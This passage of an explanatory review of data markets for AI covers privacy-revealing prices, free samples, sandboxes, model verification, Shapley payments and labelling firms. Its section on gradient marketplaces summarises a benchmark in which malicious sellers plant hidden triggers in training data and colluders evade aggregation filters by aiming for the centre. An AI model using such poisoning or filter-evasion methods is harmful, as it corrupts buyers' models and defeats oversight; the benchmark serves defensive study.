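The price a person asks for their data can also reveal what they want to hide. If ill people ask for more, a person's asking price discloses something about their health, even if the buyer never gets the record. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) calls this connection between price and data the more "insidious" obstacle to buying private data. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2014), Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth proved an impossibility result for this setting, and much of the later research has been on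 ways around it. One approach assumes that the buyer already knows how prices are distributed among the ill and among the healthy, but the buyer may find this difficult to learn without the data it is trying to buy.

Some people will not sell at any realistic price. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment, 15.5% of participants who saw the higher price list valued their data extremely highly, for example by refusing to share it at any price. Among those who saw the lower list, the share was 21.2%, perhaps because the low prices offended them. People who never sell have no chance of entering the dataset, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

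Others never see the offer. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) studied a Norwegian survey about work during the first Covid lockdown. Statistics Norway invited 10,000 randomly chosen adults and could look up employment and earnings for all of them, including those who did not reply. The researchers randomly varied the chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Of the people offered no prize, 45.7% completed the online survey, compared with 51.6% of those offered a one-in-ten chance of winning.

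Participants differed substantially from non-participants in their work and earnings, and adjusting for known characteristics did little to narrow the gap. Larger prizes widened it, because the additional people they attracted were even less like the non-participants. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in opposite directions, so their differences partly cancelled out. Larger prizes persuaded more of the first group to participate, which left less to offset the second group's difference.

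A buyer who knows the probability of each offer but not the probability that a person noticed it cannot calculate the right weights. The buyer can still use random payments to test for bias. The groups are alike before the offers go out, so if people who were offered more give different answers on average, and the money itself does not change what they say, the sample is biased.

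## How can a seller prove that its data is good?

A seller with good data loses money when buyers cannot tell it from bad data, so the seller has a reason to offer proof before the sale. Saying that the data is good proves nothing, because a seller with bad data can say the same. Buyers should be persuaded only by an offer that would cost a seller more if the data were bad, which economists call a *signal*. Examples are a free sample, which would reveal bad data, and a refund, which a seller with bad data would often have to pay.

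### Free samples

*Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan, 2026) models several sellers who can each give a buyer a few free readings. A seller's data is either good, with a low noise variance, or bad, with a high one. Each seller commits to a number of free readings before it knows which buyer will come or how good its data will be for that buyer. When the buyer arrives, the sellers learn their quality and costs, hand over the promised readings and state their costs. The buyer estimates each seller's noise from the spread of its free readings, then buys from the seller with the best combination of low noise and low cost.

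Suppose good data has a variance of 1, bad data has a variance of 100, and each is equally likely. Every seller charges $4 a reading. As in the auction example in the previous section, errors cost the buyer $40,000 times the variance of its estimate, so it orders 100 readings if it knows the variance is 1. Without samples, it expects a variance of 50.5 and orders about 711 readings from a seller picked at random. The table shows how many readings one seller can expect to sell if samples reveal quality perfectly.

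| Sellers | Nobody gives samples | Only this seller does | Everyone does | Everyone except this seller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 355 | 50 | 163 | 355 |
| 10 | 71 | 50 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 47 | 50 | 7 | 0.04 |

When there are two sellers, a seller that offers samples reduces its own expected sales from 355 readings to 50. Half the time, the samples show that its data is bad, and it loses the order. The other half, they show that its data is good, and it wins the order, but a buyer who knows the data is good needs only 100 readings. As a result, neither seller offers samples.

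With ten sellers, there are two equilibria, one in which no seller gives samples and one in which all of them do. With fifteen, a seller gains by being the only one to give samples, and a seller who gives none almost never wins once the others do. When all of them give samples, the sellers as a group are worse off, since each expects to sell 7 readings instead of 47. The buyer's total cost falls from about $5,700 to $800.

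Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove both results in general. With any number of sellers, a wide enough gap between good and bad data can lead all of them to offer no samples. For any given gap, if there are enough sellers, the only equilibrium is for them to offer the maximum number of samples. They offer the maximum because extra readings can be much more convincing. With the variances above, two identical readings still leave a 9% chance that the data is bad, so the buyer expects a variance of 10. After five identical readings, that chance falls to 0.01% and the expected variance to 1.01.

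The example makes silence look more likely than it is, because every seller earns the same profit on each reading. In the full model, sellers also compete on cost, so they earn less by staying silent. In simulations with up to ten sellers and at most five free readings, ten sellers gave all five however wide the gap between good and bad data was. Smaller groups sometimes gave none or only two. Five sellers could give either none or two when the typical error of bad data was 140 to 250 times that of good data.

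The sellers' decision not to offer samples also depends on the buyer ordering more data when it expects worse data. That makes sense for someone estimating a temperature, but a developer is more likely to refuse bad labels than to buy seven times as many. If the order size were fixed, offering samples would be profitable with as few as three sellers.

The model assumes that sellers cannot hand-pick their samples. If they could, a seller with 100 readings that are typically off by 10 degrees could easily find five within a degree of one another. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the record numbers itself, as long as the seller cannot change the records afterwards. Even fairly chosen samples show only how much the readings vary, so they cannot reveal that a batch of thermometers all read too high.

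### Samples that the buyer keeps

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the buyer uses the free readings only to judge quality. In the 2022 model by Chen and colleagues, the buyer keeps the free data and trains its machine-learning model on it. The seller has to give this data away because neither side knows at the start how useful the data will be. Both sides see the trained model's accuracy, and the seller then sets a price for the rest of the data. The seller needs to see only the trained model's answers to a public test, so the buyer can keep the model secret.

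This kind of trial often costs the seller more than it earns. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy is worth $1,000 to the buyer, and the full dataset is equally likely to bring its model to 60% or 90%. Without a trial, the buyer will pay $75,000. Now suppose a trial with a tenth of the data reveals which case it is, but also brings the model to 40% in the first case or 60% in the second. The buyer will then pay only $20,000 or $30,000 for the rest, an average of $25,000.

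Chen and colleagues prove that a seller should share nothing whenever the buyer's valuation is the product of one factor that depends on the buyer and another that depends on accuracy, as it is here. Even if the trial used up none of the data's value, good and bad results would cancel out on average and leave the seller's revenue unchanged. The seller therefore loses the value of any data it gives away and gains nothing in return.

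A trial can increase the seller's revenue when some buyers have little use for a mediocre model. Suppose the data is equally likely to produce an excellent model or a mediocre one. Every buyer would pay up to $100,000 for the excellent model, but only half would pay for the mediocre one, up to $40,000. Without a trial, the seller does best by charging $50,000, which every buyer accepts. With a trial, it can charge $100,000 for excellent data, which every buyer accepts, and $40,000 for mediocre data, which half accept. It then earns an average of $60,000 per buyer. This assumes that a model trained on the trial data alone is too poor to be useful.

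If a seller has several datasets, it also has to decide which ones to share. Chen and colleagues prove that even an approximately best choice can be too hard to compute. Selling everything without a trial always earns at least 1/*k* of the best possible revenue, where *k* is the number of types of buyer, but this guarantee is weak if buyers vary widely.

### Trial use inside a marketplace

A marketplace can let buyers test a seller's data in a *sandbox*, a closed environment from which they can't copy anything. The marketplace runs the buyer's training program there and reports only the model's accuracy. *Try Before You Buy* (Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2020) surveyed more than 75 data marketplaces and found that a few, such as Otonomo and Battlefin, offered sandboxes. Almost all the others showed buyers only a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample.

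Testing every combination of datasets quickly becomes impractical, since 16 datasets can be combined in more than 65,000 ways. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris propose testing each dataset separately. The buyer buys the dataset whose value exceeds its price by the most, then considers the next best, and stops when another purchase no longer seems worthwhile. In the basic version, the buyer has to guess how much the next dataset will add. The guess is based on how much the last dataset added compared with its accuracy when tested alone, and on how much room for improvement remains. In the assisted version, the marketplace retests the remaining datasets after each purchase, which takes at most 136 tests for 16 datasets.

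They tested both versions on public records of 11.1 million taxi rides in Chicago in 2019. The 15 largest taxi companies and a group of all the smaller ones acted as the sellers. A simulated buyer wanted to forecast hourly demand in one district, Jefferson Park, for two weeks in April. When prices were unrelated to how useful the data was, the buyer earned more than 90% of the profit it could have made by knowing the value of every combination, whichever version it used. A company's size, measured by the number of licences it held, explained only about half of the variation in how much its data improved the forecast. Many of the largest companies worked mainly in other parts of the city.

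In simulations with artificial data, the basic version also earned more than 90% of the best possible profit, as long as each extra dataset added no more than the one before. Buyers who chose without trials made less than half the best possible profit once the datasets together cost more than they were worth, and sometimes lost money. Trials helped less when the datasets were interchangeable or when their prices already reflected their value.

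They also worked less well when datasets were worth more together than apart. A list that matches customer numbers to ages and a list that matches customer numbers to purchases may each be useless alone, so a buyer who tested them separately would reject both. The study also involved no real purchases, and its simulations treated accuracy as if it were money.

A sandbox requires both sides to trust the marketplace. The seller has to believe that no data will leak, and the buyer has to believe that the marketplace reports accuracy honestly and does not copy the buyer's program. Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris suggest that sellers could instead publish the accuracy their data achieves on common tasks. This takes fewer resources, but the buyer has to trust the seller's figures.

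### Inspection without disclosure

Cryptography can reduce the need for a trusted marketplace. *Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while keeping the data private. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of patients without revealing their own numbers. Each splits its number into three random-looking parts that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each hospital then announces the sum of the parts it holds, and the three sums add up to the total.

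In a data sale, the result could be the accuracy of the buyer's model after training on the seller's data. This takes far more calculation than adding three numbers. The method also can't show that the seller will deliver the same data it tested. To prevent a switch, the seller could publish a digital fingerprint of the file before the test, and the buyer would check the delivered file against it.

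A seller can also let a buyer's software inspect the data before purchase. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace in which language-model agents buy information on behalf of people. An agent reads what a seller offers, decides whether it is worth the price, and loses all memory of anything it does not buy, whereas a human expert can't forget on demand. In the experiments, agents that could inspect information before buying it produced better results, though some made irrational choices because of biases in the underlying language models.

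The seller has to trust whoever runs the agent to delete its memory and keep no other copy. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes using a *trusted execution environment* for this, which is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The name is a play on NDA, a non-disclosure agreement. The paper is about inventors and investors, but a data sale could work in the same way:

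1. The buyer and seller each send an AI agent into the sealed environment.
2. The agents examine the information and negotiate a price.
3. If they agree, the environment releases the information and the payment at the same moment. Otherwise, neither side receives anything.

The scheme remains useful even if the agents make some mistakes, because there are limits on what the buyer's agent can spend and what the seller's agent can accept. According to the summary in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), the hardware fully protects the seller only up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, disclosing part of an invention is still better than disclosing nothing.

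Sealed hardware replaces trust in the buyer with trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the agents' judgement. Reading data is also a weaker test than training on it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) points out that inspection leaves some information asymmetry, because the buyer can know related facts that the agent doesn't. For example, an agent might approve an excellent set of chest scans without knowing that its client bought nearly identical ones last month.

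Technical protection may not reassure the most cautious sellers. In the Chinese fieldwork described in the second section, Zhang and Zhu found that sellers, especially hospitals, did not believe that using closed data rooms or keeping data on their own premises removed the risk. They expected to take the blame if anyone later leaked or misused the data.

### A parallel: testing trained models

Trained models are easier to inspect than data, because a buyer can send a model test questions without receiving a copy of it. The seller may still deliver a worse model than it advertised. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies when a seller will do so. In the paper's setup, the buyer orders at an announced quality and price, and the seller chooses what to deliver. Before paying, the buyer can test the delivered model,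 but collecting test data costs money.

Suppose a good model is worth $100,000 to the buyer and costs the seller $30,000, while a poor one is worth $40,000 and costs $10,000. The advertised price is $80,000, and a perfect test costs $3,000. If the seller always delivered the good model, the buyer would have no reason to pay for tests. But if the buyer never tested, the seller would earn more by delivering the poor one. In equilibrium, the seller delivers the poor model 7.5% of the time and the buyer tests about 29% of the time, because at those rates neither can expect a higher profit by changing how often it does so.

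If the test cost $6,000, the seller would cheat 15% of the time. If it cost $3,000 but rejected 5% of good models and passed 10% of poor ones, the seller would cheat about 11% of the time. Li and colleagues find that, in general, cheating becomes more common as tests become more expensive or less accurate.

They also find that being able to test helps both sides. In the example, the seller earns an average of $50,000 and the buyer $15,500. Without tests, the buyer would expect a poor model and pay at most $40,000, so the seller would earn no more than $30,000 and the buyer could earn nothing.

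A marketplace could do the testing instead. In *LLM eBay*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) design a market where owners sell language models they have trained to write in a particular style. A buyer who wants a similar style saves training time by starting from one of these models. Each seller describes its model's style as a list of numbers. The marketplace gives the model hidden questions, measures the style of its answers, and pays the seller more the closer the description is to the measurement. The penalty for a false description grows with the square of its distance from the truth, much like the payment rule for the thermometers.

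Checking sellers' descriptions of their data and tying payment to accuracy reduced errors in a simulation where 40% of sellers tried to mislead buyers. The average error was 0.424 without checks, 0.147 when the marketplace checked but paid a flat price, and 0.015 when payment depended on accuracy. In a test with real models, buyers needed 8.5% fewer training steps than when they relied on sellers' own descriptions, but the plausible range was wide, from 1% to 16%.

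A seller earns more by being honest only if a false description attracts too few extra buyers to make up for the lower payment per sale. With the simulation's settings, an honest seller receives about 1.6 times its listed price on average, while a seller who gives the worst description receives 0.88 times the price. The dishonest seller therefore needs at least 1.8 times as many buyers to earn more than the honest one. Shen and colleagues also assume that sellers don't train their models specifically to do well on the marketplace's test. A seller who did could give a false description and still receive full payment.

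### Reputation and provenance

When buyers can't test data well, they may judge the seller instead. Zhang and Zhu found that Chinese AI companies buying medical data "price the dataset by pricing the seller". The companies looked mainly at the hospital's official rank. They believed that highly ranked hospitals had better scanners, followed standard procedures, kept fuller records of where their data came from, and had more of the rare cases that small samples miss. A company would often spend a long time trying to persuade one top hospital, because if it succeeded, it might not have to combine data from many lesser ones. If it failed, it often tried another top hospital instead of settling for lower-ranked ones.

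A hospital's rank is hard to fake, but it measures the hospital rather than the dataset. A famous hospital can therefore charge a high price for carelessly kept records, and a small hospital with excellent records can't easily prove how good they are. The best-known hospitals, which buyers trusted most, were also among the least willing to sell because they were especially sensitive to accusations of "selling patient data".

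A seller's record with earlier customers would be more informative than its rank, because a seller that expects repeat orders risks losing them if its data is bad. But a record helps only if other buyers can see it, and a developer that drops a bad seller has little reason to warn its competitors.

Sellers can also offer written evidence. Zhang and Zhu cite Kennedy, Subramaniam and colleagues' *Revisiting Online Data Markets in 2022* (2022) on how marketplaces and contracts reveal part of what a dataset contains, including through standard descriptions, limited previews, promises about updates and corrections, and *provenance* (a record of where the data came from). By contrast, the hospital buyers relied on rank, perhaps because they were negotiating privately over sensitive records rather than buying from an online catalogue.

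A buyer can use a provenance record to learn some things that the data doesn't show, such as which hospital made a scan and how the patients were selected, but not whether the diagnosis is right. The seller usually writes the record, so a buyer can rely on it only if someone independent can confirm it or if the seller would suffer for lying.

### Warranties and liability

A warranty makes the seller pay if its data turns out to be bad. Suppose a dataset sells for $100,000 and costs $30,000 to prepare for sale, whether it is good or bad. The seller promises a refund if the data fails an agreed test, which good data fails 5% of the time and bad data 80% of the time.

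| Refund | Average profit on good data | Average profit on bad data |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| $10,000 | $69,500 | $62,000 |
| $100,000 | $65,000 | −$10,000 |

Promising a full refund is a convincing signal because only a seller with good data can afford to make that promise. Promising to refund a tenth of the price proves almost nothing, since a seller with bad data would still be willing to sell on those terms. This matters in practice because commercial data contracts often cap what each side can owe the other, as Zhang and Zhu note.

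A warranty, like the auction's test after delivery, gives a buyer who can keep a copy of the data a reason to complain even when the data is good. It therefore works only if neither side can manipulate the test. The seller must also have enough money to pay the refund.

The law can also make the buyer or the seller pay when data harms other people, for instance when someone leaks medical records or identifies patients in them. This liability affects which sellers are willing to trade, but it is not a warranty of quality, because accurate records can leak as easily as inaccurate ones. Zhang and Zhu simulated a market between hospitals and AI companies across a map of China and compared several legal rules. They conclude that society gains most when the law moves liability for harm from the seller to the buyer, who controls the data after the sale.

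The simulation results support this only weakly. Moving the whole cost of possible harm to buyers raised total welfare by 0.305 from 1.92, or about 16%, which was barely distinguishable from no effect. When buyers also shared the cost of fines and other penalties, the number of trades rose by 28%, but the gain in welfare was too small to distinguish from zero. Buyers in the simulation also do not choose how carefully to protect the data, so any gain comes from changes in who trades and at what price, not from the better safeguards that Zhang and Zhu give as their main reason for making buyers liable.

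Zhang and Zhu took the preferences in the simulation from DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, rather than from people. They asked it to play the head of a hospital or the head of data purchasing at a company, and to make 24 choices in each role it played. As a buyer, DeepSeek valued data from higher-ranked hospitals more, which matched the fieldwork. The interviews had also shown that top hospitals wanted extra money to sell, but DeepSeek's answers as a seller showed no clear effect of rank. The simulation therefore leaves out a known difference between sellers, even though the new liability rule is meant to overcome sellers' reluctance.

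## Do marketplaces and labelling firms solve the problem or add to it?

Marketplaces and labelling firms partly solve the problem and partly add to it. An intermediary can test data that a buyer isn't allowed to see, and it can learn more about a worker than any single client could. But buyers and sources then have to trust the intermediary, even though it profits from the trade and its own work is hard to observe.

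### A marketplace that sells accuracy

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2019), in *A Marketplace for Data*, designed a platform on which buyers pay for better predictions and never receive the data. In their example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock. Shops offer minute-by-minute counts of the people who walk past. The company can't tell which shops' counts would help, but it knows roughly what a better forecast is worth. A purchase has six steps:

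1. The platform sets a price per percentage point of accuracy before the company arrives.
2. The company hands over its past demand figures and bids what a percentage point is worth to it.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the platform uses the shops' data as it is. If the bid is lower, the platform adds noise to the data, and the further the bid falls short, the more noise it adds.
4. The platform trains a model and measures how much the data improved the forecast.
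5. The company receives the predictions and pays for the improvement.
6. The platform divides the money among the shops and adjusts its price for the next buyer.

The payment rule comes from the economist Roger Myerson. If a bid of *b* produces a gain in accuracy of *G*(*b*), the buyer pays

*b* × *G*(*b*) − ∫₀ᵇ *G*(*z*) d*z*.

The second term is a discount that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, as long as adding noise never improves the forecast. Suppose the price is $1,000, the undamaged data adds 10 percentage points, and a bid below the price reduces the gain in proportion. The table shows the results for a company that values each point at $600.

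| Bid per point | Points gained | Payment | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 4 | $800 | $1,600 |
| $600 | 6 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $800 | 8 | $3,200 | $1,600 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

This design largely avoids the two problems from the second section. The buyer never sees the data, so it cannot keep a copy, and it pays nothing for data that doesn't help. After each purchase, the platform works out what other prices would have earned, then uses the prices that would have earned more more often. Over many buyers, its average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned.

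However, the assumptions leave out much of what makes data hard to buy. Sellers must give the platform all their data and cannot improve it. The second condition is reasonable for shops that count passers-by anyway, but it excludes labellers who choose how carefully to work. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that buyers do not tamper with the prediction task. A company could slip false figures into the test portion of its records, which would make the forecasts look worse than they were and lower the price it paid for them.

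### Dividing the money among sellers

The platform receives one payment for a model trained on many datasets, so it has to decide how much each seller contributed. If it pays each seller for the accuracy the model would lose without that seller's data, two sellers with identical data would both receive nothing, because removing only one of the datasets wouldn't change the accuracy.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s, avoids this. The platform calculates how much each seller adds when the sellers join one at a time, then averages that amount over all possible orders. Suppose A and B have identical data worth $100. Whoever joins first adds $100 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each receives $50.

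With 20 sellers, calculating each one's value exactly requires training a model on each of more than a million combinations of datasets. Agarwal and colleagues instead sample random orders in which to add the sellers' datasets. To be 95% sure that no seller's value is off by more than 0.05, on a scale where perfect accuracy is 1, their formula requires about 14,800 orders per seller, or nearly 600,000 training runs. A platform could do this for a small forecasting model but not for a large language model.

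#### Sellers who list the same data twice

A seller paid by Shapley value can earn more by copying its data. If A lists its dataset twice under different names, the platform has three identical datasets. Each comes first in a third of the possible orderings, so A receives $66.70 and B $33.30, although the buyer gains nothing from the copy. With nine listings, A would receive $90.

Agarwal and colleagues correct this by paying less for data that resembles other data on sale. They multiply each Shapley value by

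exp(−*λ* × total similarity to the other datasets),

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 for identical data. Copying never pays if *λ* is at least the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. At that level, each identical dataset elsewhere on the platform halves a seller's payment.

| | A, plain Shapley | B, plain Shapley | A, corrected | B, corrected | Not paid out after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
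| Nobody copies | $50.00 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| A lists its data twice | $66.70 | $33.30 | $16.70 | $8.30 | $75.00 |

A now loses money by copying, but the correction halves both sellers' income even when neither copies. With *λ* equal to 1, which Agarwal and colleagues use in their example, honest sellers with identical data would receive only $18.40 each. The correction also lets A harm B. If A lists its data twice, A loses $8.30 and B loses $16.70, which might be worthwhile for A if it drives B out of the market.

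The penalty grows quickly when many honest sellers have similar data. If data from ten weather stations in one city have a pairwise similarity of 0.8, each station receives about 0.7% of its Shapley value. Yet a buyer may want all ten, because averaging their readings reduces noise.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. Agarwal and colleagues mention cosine similarity as one option, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If two unrelated shops each count about 100 people a minute, give or take 20, their lists would have a similarity of about 0.96 because the counts are always positive. To avoid this, a platform would have to subtract each shop's average from its counts before comparing them.

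Agarwal and colleagues prove that some such cost is unavoidable if sellers are anonymous. When three identical datasets appear, the platform can't tell whether they come from three sellers or two. If it treats them equally and pays out all the revenue, a seller who listed twice receives two-thirds of it. The platform must therefore either hold back money or check who the sellers are. If it keeps the money it holds back, it profits from judging datasets to be similar.

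### Tests of marketplaces that buy model updates

Hospitals and other owners of sensitive data may refuse to give a platform their records. They can instead train the buyer's model on their own computers and sell the *gradients*, the adjustments that their data would make to the model. Ten drug companies have already trained models together this way, but without paying each other for contributions. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2026) tested what might happen if a platform accepted only some gradients and paid only for those.

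Each simulated market had ten sellers. Three malicious sellers had planted a hidden trigger in half of their training data so the finished model would give a wrong answer whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers tried 12 ways of combining updates on five datasets. Seven of the methods do not reject individual sellers, so a market using them would pay everyone. The table shows some results for the other five.

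| Filter | Data | Honest sellers accepted | Malicious sellers accepted | Model accuracy | Accuracy without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | Photographs | 17.7% | 58.6% | 19.1% | 46.3% |
| FLTrust | Photographs | 98.6% | 96.1% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| MartFL | Photographs | 62.5% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 46.3% |
| MartFL | Hospital discharges | 52.5% | 57.2% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| MartFL | Shopping records | 92.1% | 5.2% | 21.2% | 49.4% |
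| Multi-Krum | Handwriting | 42.9% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% |

Because filters select updates that agree with each other, they can favour malicious sellers. For example, if each update were a single number, seven honest clinics with different patients might submit 10, 14, 18, 20, 23, 25 and 30, while three colluding sellers all submitted numbers very close to 20. A filter that keeps the five submissions nearest the average would accept all three colluders and only two of the clinics, rejecting most of the variety that the buyer was paying for. When colluding sellers in the benchmark aimed for the centre, MartFL accepted them 80% of the time, or 98% if they knew exactly where it was.

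Song and colleagues describe a consistent pattern of filters rejecting honest sellers and rewarding malicious ones, but their figures show malicious sellers with the higher acceptance rate in only 6 of the 22 combinations of filter and dataset with usable results. On handwriting, Multi-Krum kept out every malicious seller and lowered accuracy by one percentage point, but it left more than half of the honest sellers unpaid. A platform can't judge a filter by the model's accuracy alone, because FLTrust produced the most accurate model on photographs while paying nearly every malicious seller.

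Changing the payment formula did not solve the problem. When the platform paid sellers in proportion to the weight FLTrust gave them, the malicious 30% of sellers still received 24.6% of the money. An approximate Shapley value, calculated for sellers MartFL had accepted, attributed 49% of the total value to the malicious sellers. They may have deserved part of that, because half of their training data was ordinary.

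Honest sellers who add noise to protect their patients' privacy do even worse. At the strictest privacy setting, MartFL accepted 37.1% of honest sellers, down from 64.2% without the noise, while the share of malicious sellers it accepted rose from about 42% to 67%.

Rejected sellers may also leave. In a simulation of five successive tasks with MartFL, all seven honest sellers left if two unpaid rounds in a row made them quit. If they tolerated five unpaid rounds, five of them stayed. The simulation assumes that malicious sellers never leave, so it probably exaggerates how far they would take over the market. Song and colleagues suggest that sellers could put down a deposit, which they would lose if a later audit found manipulation, but this would exclude sellers who can't afford it.

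### Choosing from a catalogue

Most existing marketplaces do much less than these designs. *Data Acquisition* (Chen, Acun and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 marketplaces and data providers. Six offered only a description of the data before purchase, and another six offered a few samples. Nine did not publish prices.

They also ran a public challenge to test how well a buyer could choose with slightly better information. In each of five simulated markets, 20 sellers offered collections of short texts, with labels marking the opinion in each text as positive or negative. Each collection cost $100, and the buyer could purchase part of one. The buyer had $150, a small test set of its own, five samples from each seller, and statistics such as how strongly each text feature was related to the label. The score depended almost entirely on the accuracy of the resulting model, with a 2% weight on unspent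 money.

| Strategy | Lowest score in the five markets | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the budget equally among all 20 sellers | 73.4 | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Drop the least similar fifth, then split equally | 74.4 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| Buy from the two sellers most similar to the test set | 73.5 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| Best single seller, known only afterwards | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
| Worst single seller, known only afterwards | 32.4 | 56.0 | 45.2 |

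No strategy was best in every market. The statistics could identify most of the bad sellers but could not rank the good ones. In one market, however, a different similarity measure ranked one of the worst sellers first, and the buyer who relied on that measure scored 47.

A marketplace could therefore help buyers considerably by publishing such statistics, since the worst purchase led to a much larger loss of accuracy than an average one. The statistics in the challenge were assumed to be true, but a real platform would have to calculate them itself or check the sellers' figures.

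### Large markets with little control, or small ones with more

Checking data becomes harder as a marketplace grows. *Markets for data* (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, 2020) concludes that data markets can be large with little control over the data, or small with somewhat more control. A broker that negotiates each sale can ask where the data came from, write a detailed contract and audit how the buyer uses the data, but this takes time and limits the number of deals. A company that sells automated access to thousands of customers uses the same terms for everyone and can hardly monitor them all.

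Koutroumpis and colleagues found no working example of an open market in which many sellers trade data with many buyers. Microsoft closed its attempt at one, the Azure DataMarket, in 2017 after seven years of poor results. Marketplaces for other goods often rely on seller ratings, but Koutroumpis and colleagues doubt that ratings are enough for data, because sellers may not know how good their data is or whether they can legally sell it. Datasets are also hard to check because each has a different format and content.

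That conclusion is now partly out of date. Amazon, Databricks and Snowflake all run catalogues where many firms offer data to many customers. But in the 2025 comparison, all three showed buyers only descriptions of the data, and Amazon and Databricks did not publish prices. These marketplaces have become large mainly by leaving the checking to buyers and sellers.

### Labelling firms have hidden effort of their own

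Labelling firms recruit thousands of workers and still monitor them closely, so they seem to avoid this trade-off. But they can't fully observe the effort of the workers whose labels they buy, and the developers they sell to can't see how carefully they chose those workers, wrote the instructions or reviewed the results.

#### Who pays for bad work

Suppose a developer buys training tasks for $1,000 each, and one in ten is faulty. For $50 per task, the labelling firm could have an expert review them all before delivery. The review would catch 80% of the faulty tasks, which the workers would then have to fix without extra pay. Training on a faulty task wastes about $2,400 of computing, as estimated for task environments in the first section. The review would save the developer an average of $192 in computing per task, nearly four times the cost of the review.

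The firm may still decide against a review. If it owes the developer a refund only for faults that the developer notices, a review saves the firm $80 multiplied by the share of faults noticed. That exceeds the review's $50 cost only if the developer notices more than 62.5% of them. If the firm also had to pay for the wasted computing, reviews would be worthwhile once the developer noticed about 18%, but the caps on liability that are common in data contracts may rule this out. The developer could pay $50 extra for a review, but could not see whether the expert had read the task carefully.

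Subcontracting weakens the incentive further. Suppose three firms stand between the developer and the workers, and each can recover only half of any refund from the firm below it. If the developer gets back $1,000, the firm that manages the workers loses only $250. A review then saves that firm at most $20 per task, so it won't pay for one even if the developer notices every fault.

If a firm wrongly rejects good work, the worker may lose a day's pay, while the firm loses little unless its best workers leave. A firm that saves money by reviewing quickly therefore shifts the cost of some of its mistakes to honest workers, such as the contractors whom Scale AI banned by mistake.

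#### What a firm learns about workers, and what it reveals

A labelling firm can assess its workers with fewer tests than its clients would need between them. In the earlier photograph example, it took 13 gold questions to tell a careful worker from a guesser. If a worker labels 40 photographs for each of 25 buyers and every buyer tests separately, 325 of the 1,000 photographs are tests. A firm that handles all 25 jobs needs only 13. The firm can also threaten a careless worker with the loss of all future jobs, whereas a single buyer can withhold only its own.

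A labelling firm does not have to share what it learns about its workers, so one client's testing can make another client's data worse. Suppose half of a firm's workers are right 95% of the time and half 80%, and the firm charges the same for both. If one client tests the work thoroughly and another does not, the firm does best by sending its reliable workers to the client that tests and the rest to the other. The second client then receives 80% accuracy instead of the 87.5% it would have received from a random mix of workers.

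A client could ask the labelling firm for each worker's record. If the records identified workers by anonymous numbers, the client could compare workers and notice if the firm moved the good ones elsewhere. Names would be more useful, but they would also let the client hire the workers directly. About a third of Mercor's revenue does not go to contractors, so a client and a worker could both gain from dealing directly, while Mercor would lose its share. That may be one reason the contractor Katya never learned who her client was, although clients also have their own reasons for secrecy.

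When large developers compare suppliers, they find out whose data helped, but not whether a poor result came from the workers, the instructions or the review.

### Intermediaries that lower quality on purpose

An intermediary may also deliberately make data worse so that sources will agree to supply it. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models a person who gives data to online platforms in return for services. The platforms add noise to the data and sell it to an outside buyer, such as an advertiser. The person values the services but dislikes what the buyer learns about them. In a related model, from *Equilibria of Data Marketplaces with Privacy-Aware Sellers under Endogenous Privacy Costs* (2024), users consider, before they join, how much of their data buyers will purchase.

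Suppose each platform's service is worth $6 to the user and earns the platform $6 before running costs. Complete information about the user would be worth $12 to the buyer and would cost the user $24 in lost privacy. Under Fallah and colleagues' formulas, the platforms reveal exactly as much as the user will tolerate.

| | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the information revealed | 25% | 50% |
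| Value of services to the user | $6 | $12 |
| User's loss of privacy | $6 | $12 |
| User's net gain | $0 | $0 |
| Price the buyer pays each platform | $3 | $2 |
| Buyer's net gain | $0 | $2 |

Competition between intermediaries helps the buyer but not the source. When two platforms hold overlapping data about a user, each can charge the buyer only for what its data adds to the other's. The user gains a second service but loses privacy worth as much as that service. A platform may add more noise to its data than the user demands. If this persuades the user to leave the rival platform, the remaining one becomes the only seller and might be able to charge more for noisier data.

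The buyer in this model knows how much noise each platform has added, so the model can explain why an intermediary might sell poor data openly, but not why a labelling firm might hide poor work.

Fallah and colleagues also ask which rules would help the user. In the example, a ban on selling the data works well if each platform costs less than $6 per user to run, because both stay open and the user keeps the full $12 of services. If each costs $7, a ban would close both, so requiring a minimum amount of noise would be better. Regulators could require enough noise to cut the revealed information from 50% to about 19%. Each platform would still earn the $1 it needs from the buyer, and the user would gain about $7.50. If some platforms are cheap to run and others expensive, the user does best when the ban applies only to the cheap ones and the others must add noise.

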